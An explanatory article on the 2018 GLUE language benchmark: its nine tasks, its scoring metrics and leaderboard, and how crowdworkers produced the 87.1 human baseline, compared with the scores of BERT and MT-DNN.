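# The GLUE language benchmark of 2018 and its human baseline of 87.1

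## What GLUE was built to test and how it is scored

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems with a common scoring rule, for comparing computer systems that process written English. Each of its nine tasks is about a single sentence or a pair of sentences, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems. Six researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released it in April 2018: Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh, Julian Michael, Felix Hill, Omer Levy and Samuel Bowman.

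When GLUE was released, it had no overall human score. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured one in *Human vs. Muppet* using crowdworkers, people who do short labelling jobs through an online platform. The crowdworkers' score of 87.1 out of 100 became GLUE's human baseline, the reference point for machine scores. It is an average of nine quite different quantities, so interpreting it correctly requires some knowledge of them.

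### Aim and design

Researchers at the time usually designed a model for one task, often for one dataset, and such models struggled with text from other sources. With *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to encourage systems that apply what they learn about English from one task to others. They expected that, to score well, a model would have to share most of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across all nine tasks, with only a small part specific to each.

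Wang and colleagues built GLUE's tasks from existing datasets. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Bowman called the result "a fairly representative sample" of the problems that the research community found interesting, and "pretty straightforward for humans". GLUE also inherited each dataset's labelling conventions and flaws. Wang and colleagues warned that the texts and labels contain stereotypes and that the collection does not cover every dialect of English.

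A model learns a task from training examples, which are items with the right answer attached. GLUE supplies 393,000 of them for one task and 634 for another. This range suited GLUE's designers, who allowed teams to submit a separate model for each of the nine tasks but expected that on some of the small tasks such models would lose to a system that had learned useful knowledge elsewhere.

GLUE accepts any system that can take one sentence or a pair of sentences and return an answer, regardless of how it works inside. An earlier collection, SentEval, accepted only sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing it with another. That rule excluded models that match up the words of two sentences, even though those models were performing better. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which is not part of GLUE, the best of them had reached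 89.3% by April 2018, compared with 86.3% for the best encoder.

### The nine tasks

The tasks fall into three groups: single sentences (CoLA and SST-2), similarity and paraphrase (MRPC, STS-B and QQP), and inference (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI).

| Task | Question for the system | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
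| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Are these two questions equivalent? | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | Accuracy on two test sections |
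| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 108,000 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the second sentence give the pronoun in the first its right meaning? | 634 | Accuracy |

GLUE's table lists 7,000 training examples for STS-B, but *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, lists 5,700. The higher figure probably includes the 1,500 examples in the development set, the labelled data that researchers use to tune a model before the final test.

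CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of sentences from 22 books and journal articles on linguistic theory, with expert judgments of whether each is possible English. To give an invented example, "The boys put the lamp on the shelf" is acceptable, but "The boys put the lamp" is not. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is much closer to an everyday reading task.

MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) contains pairs of sentences from online news, and QQP (Quora Question Pairs) contains pairs of questions that users posted on Quora. In both, the system must decide whether the two mean the same thing. In STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark), human annotators graded the similarity of each pair of sentences on a scale, and the system must predict the grade.

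The inference group tests textual entailment, or natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The ferry left an hour late because of fog" implies "The ferry did not leave on time," contradicts "The ferry left on schedule," and neither implies nor rules out "The passengers complained." MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, labels these three relations entailment, contradiction and neutral. Its material includes transcribed speech, fiction and government reports. One section of its test set comes from the same sources as the training examples, and the other comes from different sources. RTE merges data from four of the annual Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges and has only two labels, entailment and not entailment.

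QNLI was adapted from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Wang and colleagues paired each question with sentences from its paragraph and asked whether the sentence contains the answer. They chose the cases so that matching words would help little. In half of them, the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. In the other half it did, but another sentence was nearly as similar.

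WNLI derives from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "Maria lent Joan an umbrella because she had forgotten hers," "she" is Joan. A system given this sentence should answer that "Joan had forgotten hers" follows from it and that "Maria had forgotten hers" does not. If the ending is changed to "because she had brought two," "she" becomes Maria. Such items are designed so that simple statistics about words are not enough and a reader has to know something about lending and umbrellas.

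### Metrics

Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the dataset's own answers, called reference labels. It works well when the possible answers are about equally common. When one answer is much more common than the others, a system can reach fairly high accuracy by always giving that answer. For three of its tasks, GLUE therefore follows earlier practice and uses other measures instead of accuracy or alongside it.

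For CoLA they used the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Let a be the number of acceptable sentences that the system labels acceptable, d the unacceptable ones it labels unacceptable, b the unacceptable ones it wrongly accepts, and c the acceptable ones it wrongly rejects. The correlation is then

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

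If a system is tested on 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable, and it accepts 63 of the 70 and rejects 15 of the other 30, its accuracy is 78%. Its Matthews correlation is (63 × 15 − 15 × 7) divided by the square root of 78 × 70 × 22 × 30, or about 0.44. GLUE multiplies the correlation by 100, so the system's CoLA score would be 44. CoLA scores look low beside those for the other tasks partly because CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation.

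The second metric for MRPC and QQP is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pairs the system called equivalent that really are, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, so it stays low if either is low. It is less useful for identifying systems that guess when most pairs are equivalent. In MRPC, 68% of pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answers yes has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 81.

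Only 37% of the question pairs in QQP are equivalent, and F1 depends heavily on that share. The simplest neural baseline in the GLUE paper had an accuracy of 85.3 and an F1 of 82.0 on the development set, but 81.7 and 61.4 on the test set. F1 fell by more than 20 points while accuracy fell by less than 4, which suggests that equivalent pairs are scarcer in the test set.

STS-B has grades instead of labels. The Pearson correlation measures how close the predicted and human grades come to lying on a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the two sets of grades agree on the order of the pairs.

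### The leaderboard and the GLUE score

To enter the leaderboard, a team runs its system on the test set, the examples kept back for scoring, and uploads the predictions to a server. The server compares them with the reference labels and returns a score for each task and one overall. The creators of the CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI data shared the test labels privately with the GLUE team, so competitors could not look them up. The site limits each user to two submissions a day. Without a limit, a team could upload hundreds of slightly different versions and keep whichever happened to fit the hidden labels.

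The overall GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the server averages those first. For example, the top entry on the early leaderboard, a model from the GLUE authors, scored 77.3 and 83.5 on MRPC, which average to 80.4. Its nine task scores, in the order of the table above, were 18.9, 91.6, 80.4, 71.95, 73.4, 75.75, 81.7, 61.2 and 65.1. They add up to 620.0, and dividing by nine gives a GLUE score of 68.9.

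Each task makes up one ninth of the GLUE score, whatever its size. QQP has 391,000 test pairs and WNLI has 146, so a single extra correct answer on WNLI raises the score by almost 0.08 of a point, while thousands of extra correct answers on QQP may barely change it. The average also mixes percentages with correlations, so a GLUE score of 80 does not mean that a system answered 80% of the questions correctly.

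### First results

Wang and colleagues tested several models to give later entrants a point of comparison. Their main design was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Some versions used ELMo, word representations from a model already trained on a large body of text. Some used attention, a mechanism that compares the words of two sentences directly. The version with both, trained on all the tasks together, did best.

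Its score is 70.0 in the paper's final table and 68.9 in the paper's picture of the leaderboard. The two figures come from different runs, and 68.9 is the older one, since Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues cited it as the previous best in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in June 2018. Later accounts use both figures. Nangia and Bowman give 70.0 as the score at launch, and Quanta Magazine gives 69 as the ceiling.

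*GLUE* (2018) changed its conclusion about its central idea between versions. The April 2018 abstract reported that multi-task and transfer methods brought no immediate substantial improvement over training a separate model for each task. The final abstract reported a gain from training on all tasks together. The early leaderboard results were already mixed. Joint training raised the score of the model with ELMo and attention from 64.8 to 68.9, but lowered the score of the model with ELMo alone from 66.2 to 64.9.

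Some tasks were too hard for every baseline. The best entry on the early leaderboard scored 61.7% on RTE, where the two answers are about equally common. Three entries scored 0.0 on CoLA, no better than uninformed guessing. On WNLI, the correct answer is "not entailment" for 65.1% of the test pairs, and no model did better than always giving that answer, though several matched it. The jointly trained models scored between 9.9% and 32.4% on the WNLI development set, which is so far below half on a yes-or-no question that they must have been wrong systematically. Devlin and colleagues later pointed out that GLUE's website acknowledged problems with how this dataset was constructed.

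### The diagnostic set

A model might do well on the nine tasks through superficial tricks, so Wang and colleagues added a small diagnostic set of hand-written sentence pairs with the three entailment labels. They tagged each pair with the linguistic phenomena it involves, which fall under word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first sentence follows from the second but not the other way around, so a model that relies only on how many words they share will get one direction wrong.

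Each model's MNLI classifier labeled these pairs and was scored with a correlation that extends the Matthews correlation to three classes. The best model reached 0.28. Models did fairly well on sentences with "all", apparently because the word itself was a sufficient cue, but often failed on double negation.

For comparison, six researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, labelled 50 of the pairs and averaged 0.80 on the same measure. This was the only human figure published with GLUE, and it is easy to confuse with the later baseline. However, the diagnostic set is not part of the GLUE score, the annotators were experts, and a three-class correlation of 0.80 cannot easily be converted into leaderboard points. GLUE's creators offered the set as a tool for analysing errors and advised against using it to rank categories of phenomena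 against each other.

### GPT and BERT

In June 2018 OpenAI presented GPT, which soon beat the low baselines with a score of 72.8. The model first learned to predict the next word in a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on the examples of one task. GPT raised the best CoLA result from 35.0 to 45.4, but its 56.0 on RTE was below the 61.7 of a GLUE baseline.

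Google's BERT followed in October 2018 with a score of 80.5. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the word pieces in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, whereas GPT used only the words to the left. They trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. GLUE was meant to encourage models that share knowledge across tasks, and BERT did so, but that knowledge came almost entirely from pretraining on raw text rather than from training on other GLUE tasks. The tasks with little data benefited most. BERT scored 15 points higher than GPT on CoLA and 14 points higher on RTE, which together account for about two fifths of the rise in the GLUE score.

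The BERT team submitted the more common answer for every WNLI pair instead of attempting the task. This scored 65.1, which contributes 7.2 points to BERT's GLUE score of 80.5. Their paper also reports an average of 82.1 for the same model, but that average excludes WNLI, counts the two sections of MNLI separately and uses only one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, so it should not be compared with GLUE scores.

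Bowman told Quanta Magazine that on many tasks BERT's scores were close to what the GLUE team had thought was the limit, though that limit was a guess. Nangia and Bowman note that models built on BERT had come extremely close to the human score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, and that BERT had outscored individual expert annotators on SWAG, a test of choosing plausible continuations. For GLUE, human scores existed for a few of the nine tasks, but different groups had collected them by different methods, and there was no human average to compare with BERT's 80.5. If people averaged 95, the benchmark would be useful for years, but if they averaged 82, its usefulness was nearly over.

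## How crowdworkers produced the 87.1

Human scores already existed for a few GLUE tasks, but the examples that Nangia and Bowman list were measured too differently for their average to mean anything. For CoLA, five experts had voted on 200 sentences and reached a Matthews correlation of 71.3. For the public Winograd schemas, which resemble WNLI's, crowdworkers had an average accuracy of 92.1%. For RTE, the available figures ranged from 80% to 97% depending on the year of the challenge, and they measured how often annotators agreed with one another, not how often they matched the reference labels.

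Nangia and Bowman therefore used one method to collect new answers for all nine tasks, and scored them the way GLUE scores a machine's answers. The result went onto the leaderboard in February 2019, according to Quanta Magazine. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, a 2019 paper by Liu, He and colleagues on a Microsoft model called MT-DNN, supports that date, since it lists a human score of 87.1 among results taken from the leaderboard on 25 February. Nangia and Bowman dated their paper 24 May and published it at a conference in Florence in July.

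### Hiring and training

The workers came from Hybrid, an online platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker had to complete a short training exercise for a task before labelling its test examples. The training paid $7.60 an hour on average and the labelling $17.

In the exercise, workers read a page of instructions and then labelled 20 random examples from the task's development set, five to a page. A "Show" button at the bottom of each page revealed the reference labels, with those the worker got wrong in red. Workers who got fewer than 13 of the 20 (65%) right did not qualify for the main job.

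Nangia and Bowman deliberately set a low pass mark, meant only to encourage a reasonable effort. The platform could not stop workers from pressing the button and then changing their answers, so a high mark would not have separated good annotators from people who copied. Some guessers would have passed even without copying, because a person who answers at random on a task with two equally common labels gets 13 or more out of 20 about 13% of the time.

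There was little screening afterwards. In its *WNLI FAQ*, the NYU Center for Data Science promised workers on that task that it would not reject their work unless they were clearly labelling many items without reading them. The quality of the human score therefore depended heavily on asking several people about each example.

### What the workers read

The instructions had to turn each dataset's conventions into a question that people could answer without expert training. CoLA's labels are expert judgments of whether a sentence is possible English. The NYU Center for Data Science instead told workers that someone had spoken the sentence and asked them to work out "if the speaker is a native speaker of English". The instructions gave "A hundred men surrounded the fort" as an example of a fluent sentence and "The problem perceives easily" as an example of one that a non-native speaker might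 have said. The two questions usually have the same answer, but not always, since many non-native speakers produce grammatical sentences.

For WNLI, the NYU Center for Data Science asked crowdworkers whether a first sentence clearly implies a second. In the first sentence of one of its two examples, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". The second sentence is that the ball was made of styrofoam. The right answer is "incorrect", because a styrofoam ball would not break a table, so "it" must refer to the table.

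For STS-B, the NYU Center for Data Science gave workers a scale from 0, for completely dissimilar sentences, to 5, for equivalent ones, with an example at every step. The GLUE paper gives the range as 1 to 5. This difference does not affect scores, because shifting a scale or stretching it evenly changes neither of the task's two correlations.

Workers also learned something about how common each label was. The NYU Center for Data Science's *RTE FAQ* and *SST FAQ* told them that the two labels were equally frequent and to reconsider their approach if they chose one most of the time. For WNLI, they learned that "incorrect" was more common and to think again if their answers were balanced or leaned towards "correct". A model has to learn such proportions from its training examples. The workers had seen only 20 examples, too few to estimate the proportions well, and the hints partly made up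 for this.

### From five answers to one

Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random examples from the test set of each task except WNLI, whose test set is too small. For WNLI they used 145 examples, having lost two others through an error in preparing the data. (That implies a test set of 147, although GLUE's own figure is 146.) Five different workers labelled each example, giving 20,725 answers for 4,145 examples.

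Nangia and Bowman used test examples because they wanted numbers that they could compare directly with the leaderboard, and for some tasks the development and test sets differ in character. Development examples would have been easier to use, since their labels are public.

The label that most of the five workers chose counted as the human answer. Voting this way removes many individual mistakes. If each worker were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. Real mistakes are often related, because the same confusing sentence misleads several people, so the actual gain is smaller. The 87.1 is the score of these majority votes, so a typical worker answering alone would probably have scored lower.

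With five votes per example, ties are impossible on tasks with two labels. MNLI has three labels, so two of them can get two votes each, which happened on about 2% of its examples. Nangia and Bowman broke these ties by choosing the label that was more common in the development set. For STS-B, where the answers are numerical scores, they used the mean of the five scores.

The leaderboard accepts only predictions for whole test sets, so the researchers could not upload the crowdworkers' answers, which covered only a sample of each. They sent the answers privately to GLUE's organisers, who scored them against the hidden labels.

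### Calculating the average

Four of the nine tasks produced two numbers each, which have to be averaged first:

- MRPC: accuracy 80.8 and F1 86.3, giving 83.55
- STS-B: Pearson 92.7 and Spearman 92.6, giving 92.65
- QQP: accuracy 80.4 and F1 59.5, giving 69.95
- MNLI: 92.0 on test examples from the same sources as the training data and 92.8 on those from other sources, giving 92.4

The other five scores are 66.4 on CoLA, 97.8 on SST-2, 91.2 on QNLI, 93.6 on RTE and 95.9 on WNLI. In the usual order of the tasks, the sum is

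66.4 + 97.8 + 83.55 + 92.65 + 69.95 + 92.4 + 91.2 + 93.6 + 95.9 = 783.45.

A ninth of that is 87.05, which the leaderboard and the paper give as 87.1.

Two tasks, CoLA and QQP, lower the average. People scored 66.4 on CoLA and 69.95 on QQP, but between 83 and 98 on the other seven tasks. The CoLA figure is a Matthews correlation, not the percentage of sentences on which the workers agreed with the linguists. If people had scored 90 on both CoLA and QQP, the human baseline would have been 91.9.

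### People, BERT and MT-DNN in May 2019

By the time the paper appeared, MT-DNN had overtaken BERT. Liu and colleagues built MT-DNN by training BERT further on all the GLUE tasks together, then fine-tuning a copy for each task. Nangia and Bowman nickname it "BigBird", following a fashion for naming language models after Sesame Street characters, which is also why their title mentions a Muppet. A later Google model called BigBird is unrelated.

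The table shows their results, with paired metrics averaged.

| Task | People | BERT | MT-DNN | People minus MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | +2.2 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 | −6.1 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 | +3.4 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 | −11.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 | +4.75 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
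| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | +8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | +30.8 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | +3.2 |

People led both models on six tasks and trailed both on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. They trailed by the most on QQP, where Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the dataset's labels.

The human lead over BERT came almost entirely from RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the fewest training examples. The human scores add up to 58.75 points more than BERT's, and these two tasks account for 54.3 of those points. On the other seven tasks, the human wins and losses nearly cancel out.

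MT-DNN then removed much of the gap on RTE by scoring 15 points higher than BERT, which accounts for half of its total gain over BERT across the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman suggest that training on several tasks at once let the model apply what it had learned from MNLI, a nearly identical task with more than 150 times as many examples.

Nangia and Bowman give MT-DNN's score as 82.9 in their introduction but 83.9 in the abstract and the table. The lower figure is left over from an earlier draft, which used it throughout. The human scores are the same in both versions, so the human lead shrank from 4.2 points to 3.2 while the paper was being revised, and from 3.9 to 1.0 on CoLA. In both abstracts, they write that the workers "robustly" outperform the best system on six tasks, but by May that was too strong for CoLA, where a one-point difference on 500 sentences could easily be chance.

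### How much WNLI carried

Nangia and Bowman call WNLI the one striking exception to a mostly small gap between people and machines. They do not calculate its effect on the average, but their table provides the figures to do so. The 30.8-point gap on WNLI accounts for 3.4 points of the GLUE score, more than the entire human lead of 3.2 points over MT-DNN. Without WNLI, MT-DNN leads 86.2 to 85.9.

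The human lead therefore depended on a test set of 146 sentence pairs. If MT-DNN had answered 42 more of them correctly, it would have matched the human score on GLUE as a whole, even without improving on any other task.

The gap also probably didn't measure anything MT-DNN had learned. MT-DNN and BERT both scored 65.1, exactly the score for always giving the more common answer, and Liu and colleagues noted that no system on the leaderboard had ever beaten it. Several papers blamed the dataset, but Nangia and Bowman rejected the idea that the task was broken. The workers answered 139 of 145 questions correctly, and the resulting 95.9 was the second-highest of their nine scores, so people could clearly answer the questions. Nangia and Bowman attributed the systems' low scores to the small training set and the absence of simple statistical cues, and called such tasks a blind spot for neural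 networks. Even if they were right, 3.4 points of the workers' overall lead came from a single known weakness, which later systems largely overcame.

### The two versions of QNLI

The QNLI comparison has a different problem. GLUE's organisers released a slightly revised version of the task after the crowdworkers had finished, so the human score of 91.2 is for the original test set and MT-DNN's 95.8 is for the new one. The new version seems to have been a little easier, at least for machines, since BERT's larger model gained 1.6 points on it and its smaller model 0.5. Nangia and Bowman concluded that 91.2 was a reasonable, if very conservative, estimate for the new version too. However, nobody had tested people on it, and two models' gains are weak evidence of how much people would have gained.

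According to the notes to Nangia and Bowman's table, BERT's QNLI score of 92.7 is from the original version of the task. This is probably a mistake, since Liu and colleagues list the same score among results on the latest test set. If BERT gained 1.6 points from the change of version, it scored about 91.1 on the original, just below the workers' 91.2 on that same version.

MT-DNN's lead is too large for the same explanation, but it may come partly from a change in the task. In GLUE, models judge each sentence on its own, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs to compare the candidate sentences for a question and rank the right one highest. On the original development set, BERT scored 90.5 when it judged each pair separately, while a BERT-based model that ranked the candidates scored 96.1. Choosing the best of several sentences is easier than judging one alone, and the crowdworkers, who labelled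 randomly sampled pairs, did not have the other candidates to compare.

Microsoft was still using ranking that spring. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an MT-DNN trained partly on the combined predictions of several other copies. It had a GLUE score of 83.7 on 1 April, and its results on most tasks match or nearly match those in Nangia and Bowman's table. For QNLI, Liu and colleagues merged the results of a ranking model trained on the original data and an ordinary classifier trained on the revised data, and reached 96.0. The 95.8 in the May comparison probably came from a similar combination.

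Leaving QNLI out as well as WNLI reverses the order again:

| Tasks included | People | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| All except WNLI | 85.9 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| All except WNLI and QNLI | 85.2 | 81.0 | 84.8 |

On the seven remaining tasks, people were still clearly ahead of BERT, by 4.2 points. Their 0.4-point lead over MT-DNN was too small to show which was better, because each human score was based on 500 examples.

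## Why the authors called 87.1 conservative, and where that holds

Nangia and Bowman subtitled their paper "A Conservative Estimate of Human Performance on the GLUE Benchmark", meaning that people could probably do better than 87.1, since the workers were not experts and had little training. To support the claim, they pointed to an expert score on CoLA and analysed the examples on which all five workers agreed. They also retrained BERT on small samples to test it with preparation closer to the workers' own.

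### Experts and crowdworkers on CoLA

The expert score comes from *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), the paper that introduced CoLA. Five PhD students in linguistics, all native speakers of English, judged 200 sentences from the CoLA development set. Their majority vote reached a Matthews correlation of 71.3 on GLUE's scale, 4.9 points above the crowdworkers' 66.4. Nangia and Bowman attributed the difference to expertise.

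This is weak evidence. The gap of 4.9 points could easily be chance, because one study used 200 sentences and the other 500. With samples that size, the standard error of the difference, the typical amount by which the random choice of sentences shifts it, is roughly six or seven points. The two groups also answered different questions, since the students judged whether a sentence was acceptable and the workers judged whether a native speaker had said it. Even if the gap is real, replacing 66.4 with 71.3 would raise the human baseline only from 87.1 to 87.6.

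The students' majority vote contradicted CoLA's label on 13% of the sentences. Warstadt and colleagues attributed one or two percentage points of this to errors in scanning the source books, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect between the linguists and the students. On average, a student agreed with the group's vote on 93% of sentences but with CoLA's labels on only 86.1%. Each student's own vote counted towards the group's, which inflates the 93% somewhat, but the students still seem to have shared judgments that the labels do not reflect.

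Warstadt and colleagues therefore called the vote a rough upper bound on human performance. A system trained on 8,500 of CoLA's labels could learn their peculiarities and score above 71.3 without being better than the students at judging English.

### The labels of QQP

The best case for calling 87.1 conservative is QQP, the task on which people trailed BERT by the most. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material Quora used to create the dataset, and they could not work out simple instructions from the data. They printed 25 random pairs from the development set to show the difficulty.

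"How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" count as equivalent, although the second question is narrower. "How do you know if you're in love?" and "How can you know if you're in love or just attracted to someone?" also count as equivalent. But "Which European countries provide mostly free university education to Indian citizen?" and "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" count as different, although one is again a narrower version of the other. A worker would get the interview and love pairs wrong by requiring exactly the same meaning, and the free education pair wrong by accepting a slightly narrower question.

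The workers' accuracy of 80.4% on 500 pairs means that they made 98 mistakes. F1 equals 2t / (2t + m), where t is the number of equivalent pairs correctly found and m is the number of mistakes, so their F1 of 59.5 means that they found 72 equivalent pairs. By the same arithmetic, BERT found about 69 equivalent pairs in every 500 and made about 54 mistakes. Even if all 54 mistakes were equivalent pairs that BERT had missed, equivalent pairs would make up less than a quarter of the test set. Someone who always answered "not equivalent" would therefore be right on at least 75% of pairs, not far below the workers' 80.4%.

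Much simpler systems than BERT had already beaten the workers' score on QQP before anyone measured it. The best overall baseline at GLUE's launch scored 84.3 in accuracy and 63.1 in F1, and 16 of the 17 baselines in Wang and colleagues' final table were more accurate than the workers. The exception averaged word representations.

These baselines probably beat people because they had learned from 364,000 training examples which questions Quora's annotators counted as duplicates, not because they understood the questions better. Nangia and Bowman suggest that workers might have learned this too if they had seen more examples, but they did not test it. If people had matched BERT on QQP, the human baseline would have been 88.2.

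### Examples on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman then looked only at the examples on which all five workers agreed. They reasoned that this would remove both examples that the instructions left unclear and examples that were hard even for someone who understood the task. To separate the two effects, they needed BERT's score on the same examples. BERT had learned each dataset's conventions from its training data, so unclear instructions could not lower its score. If people improved more than BERT did, unclear instructions had probably lowered the human score.

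With permission from BERT's creators, GLUE's organisers calculated its scores. In the table, paired metrics are averaged.

| Task | People, unanimous examples | BERT, same examples | Human lead there | Human lead on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 83.6 | 69.2 | +14.4 | +5.9 |
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 97.5 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
| MRPC | 91.9 | 90.8 | +1.1 | −3.8 |
| STS-B | 96.8 | 89.05 | +7.75 | +5.6 |
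| QQP | 81.75 | 85.25 | −3.5 | −10.75 |
| MNLI | 98.85 | 93.6 | +5.25 | +6.1 |
| QNLI | 95.1 | 93.6 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| RTE | 97.4 | 73.0 | +24.4 | +23.5 |
| WNLI | 97.5 | 59.3 | +38.2 | +30.8 |
| GLUE score | 93.7 | 83.5 | +10.2 | +6.6 |

The human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, an increase of 3.6, although Nangia and Bowman write 3.1 in their text. Their earlier draft has the same scores and the same 3.1, so a late change to the table did not cause the mistake.

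About 0.6 of the 3.6-point increase comes from a change in the mix of WNLI labels and is unrelated to reading. BERT's entry always gave the more common answer on WNLI, and its score fell from 65.1 to 59.3 only because that answer was rarer among the unanimous pairs. Nangia and Bowman do not give the number of unanimous examples, but the WNLI scores of 97.5 and 59.3 are possible only if 81 or 118 of the 145 pairs were unanimous.

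The 93.7 is not an estimate of how well experts would do, because the workers' own agreement decided which examples counted. If each worker is right 80% of the time on a task with two labels, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will agree on about a third of the examples and be right on 99.9% of those. Their accuracy rises without any gain in skill because the selection removes almost every example on which any of them made a mistake.

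*JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, contains an extreme case of such selection. Its creators collected human votes on 1,751 sentences from one part of the dataset and deleted the 380 on which the vote contradicted the label, leaving 1,371. The deletion necessarily raised agreement between vote and label from 78% to 100%.

Scoring BERT on the same examples does not fully solve this problem. Selecting examples by human agreement directly removes people's mistakes, but it removes BERT's only on examples that both got wrong. The human lead would therefore probably have grown even with perfect instructions, especially on tasks where people had made many mistakes, such as CoLA and QQP. Nangia and Bowman took the large human gains on MRPC and QQP as evidence that imprecise instructions had lowered the workers' scores, but selection alone could produce the same pattern.

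The mistakes that remained after the selection are better evidence. On QQP, all five workers agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference label in 10.6% of the examples. The figure was 9.8% on MRPC, the other paraphrase task, and zero on SST-2. Five people making unrelated mistakes would almost never all be wrong on the same example. The workers must have understood the task differently from the dataset's annotators, or the labels must be wrong.

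### BERT with fewer training examples

The workers saw 20 labelled examples per task, while BERT trained on as many as 393,000. To narrow the difference, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples of each task, using its creators' public code and settings.

| Task | People | BERT, all examples | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
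| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 87.35 | 81.4 | 77.35 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 86.45 | 82.95 | 76.25 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 76.65 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| GLUE score, as published | 87.1 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
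| GLUE score, recalculated | 87.1 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 68.5 |

Two of the published averages do not match the task scores. The correct averages for 5,000 and 1,000 examples are 77.2 and 72.8, so BERT's decline was a little less steep at first than the paper suggests.

With 1,000 training examples or fewer, BERT scored below people on all nine tasks, including the three on which it had been ahead. With 500 examples, its score fell most on CoLA and MNLI, by more than 20 points each, but by only 7 on QNLI. Nangia and Bowman suggest that the drop on QNLI was smaller partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's pretraining data.

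The low-data scores bring the number of labelled examples closer to what the workers had, though 500 is still 25 times as many as 20. Labelled examples are also only one part of preparation, and there is no obvious way to equalize the rest. The workers had a lifetime of English and instructions explaining what each label meant. BERT had no instructions and had to learn each task from the labels, but its pretraining covered 3.3 billion words, which would take a person about 300 years to read at 30,000 words a day.

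The human answers are the same in every column, so the experiment measures how quickly BERT learned a task from labels, not whether 87.1 is too low. To find out whether more training would have raised the human score, someone would have to train workers on more examples.

Low-data scores also depend on how researchers run the training. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained the same large BERT model on 1,000 MNLI examples. It scored 52.2 with a standard procedure and 68.8 when they trained for longer and reset the model's top layers to random values. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) also tested longer training, using 1,000 examples but as many steps as for the full dataset, and found that most of the extra variation between runs disappeared.

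However, a poor procedure probably explains little of the decline that Nangia and Bowman found. They scored 67.4 on MNLI with 1,000 examples, close to Zhang and colleagues' improved result, and 86.6 on QNLI, where Zhang and colleagues' best was 82.1. The two teams used different test examples, so the comparison is only approximate.

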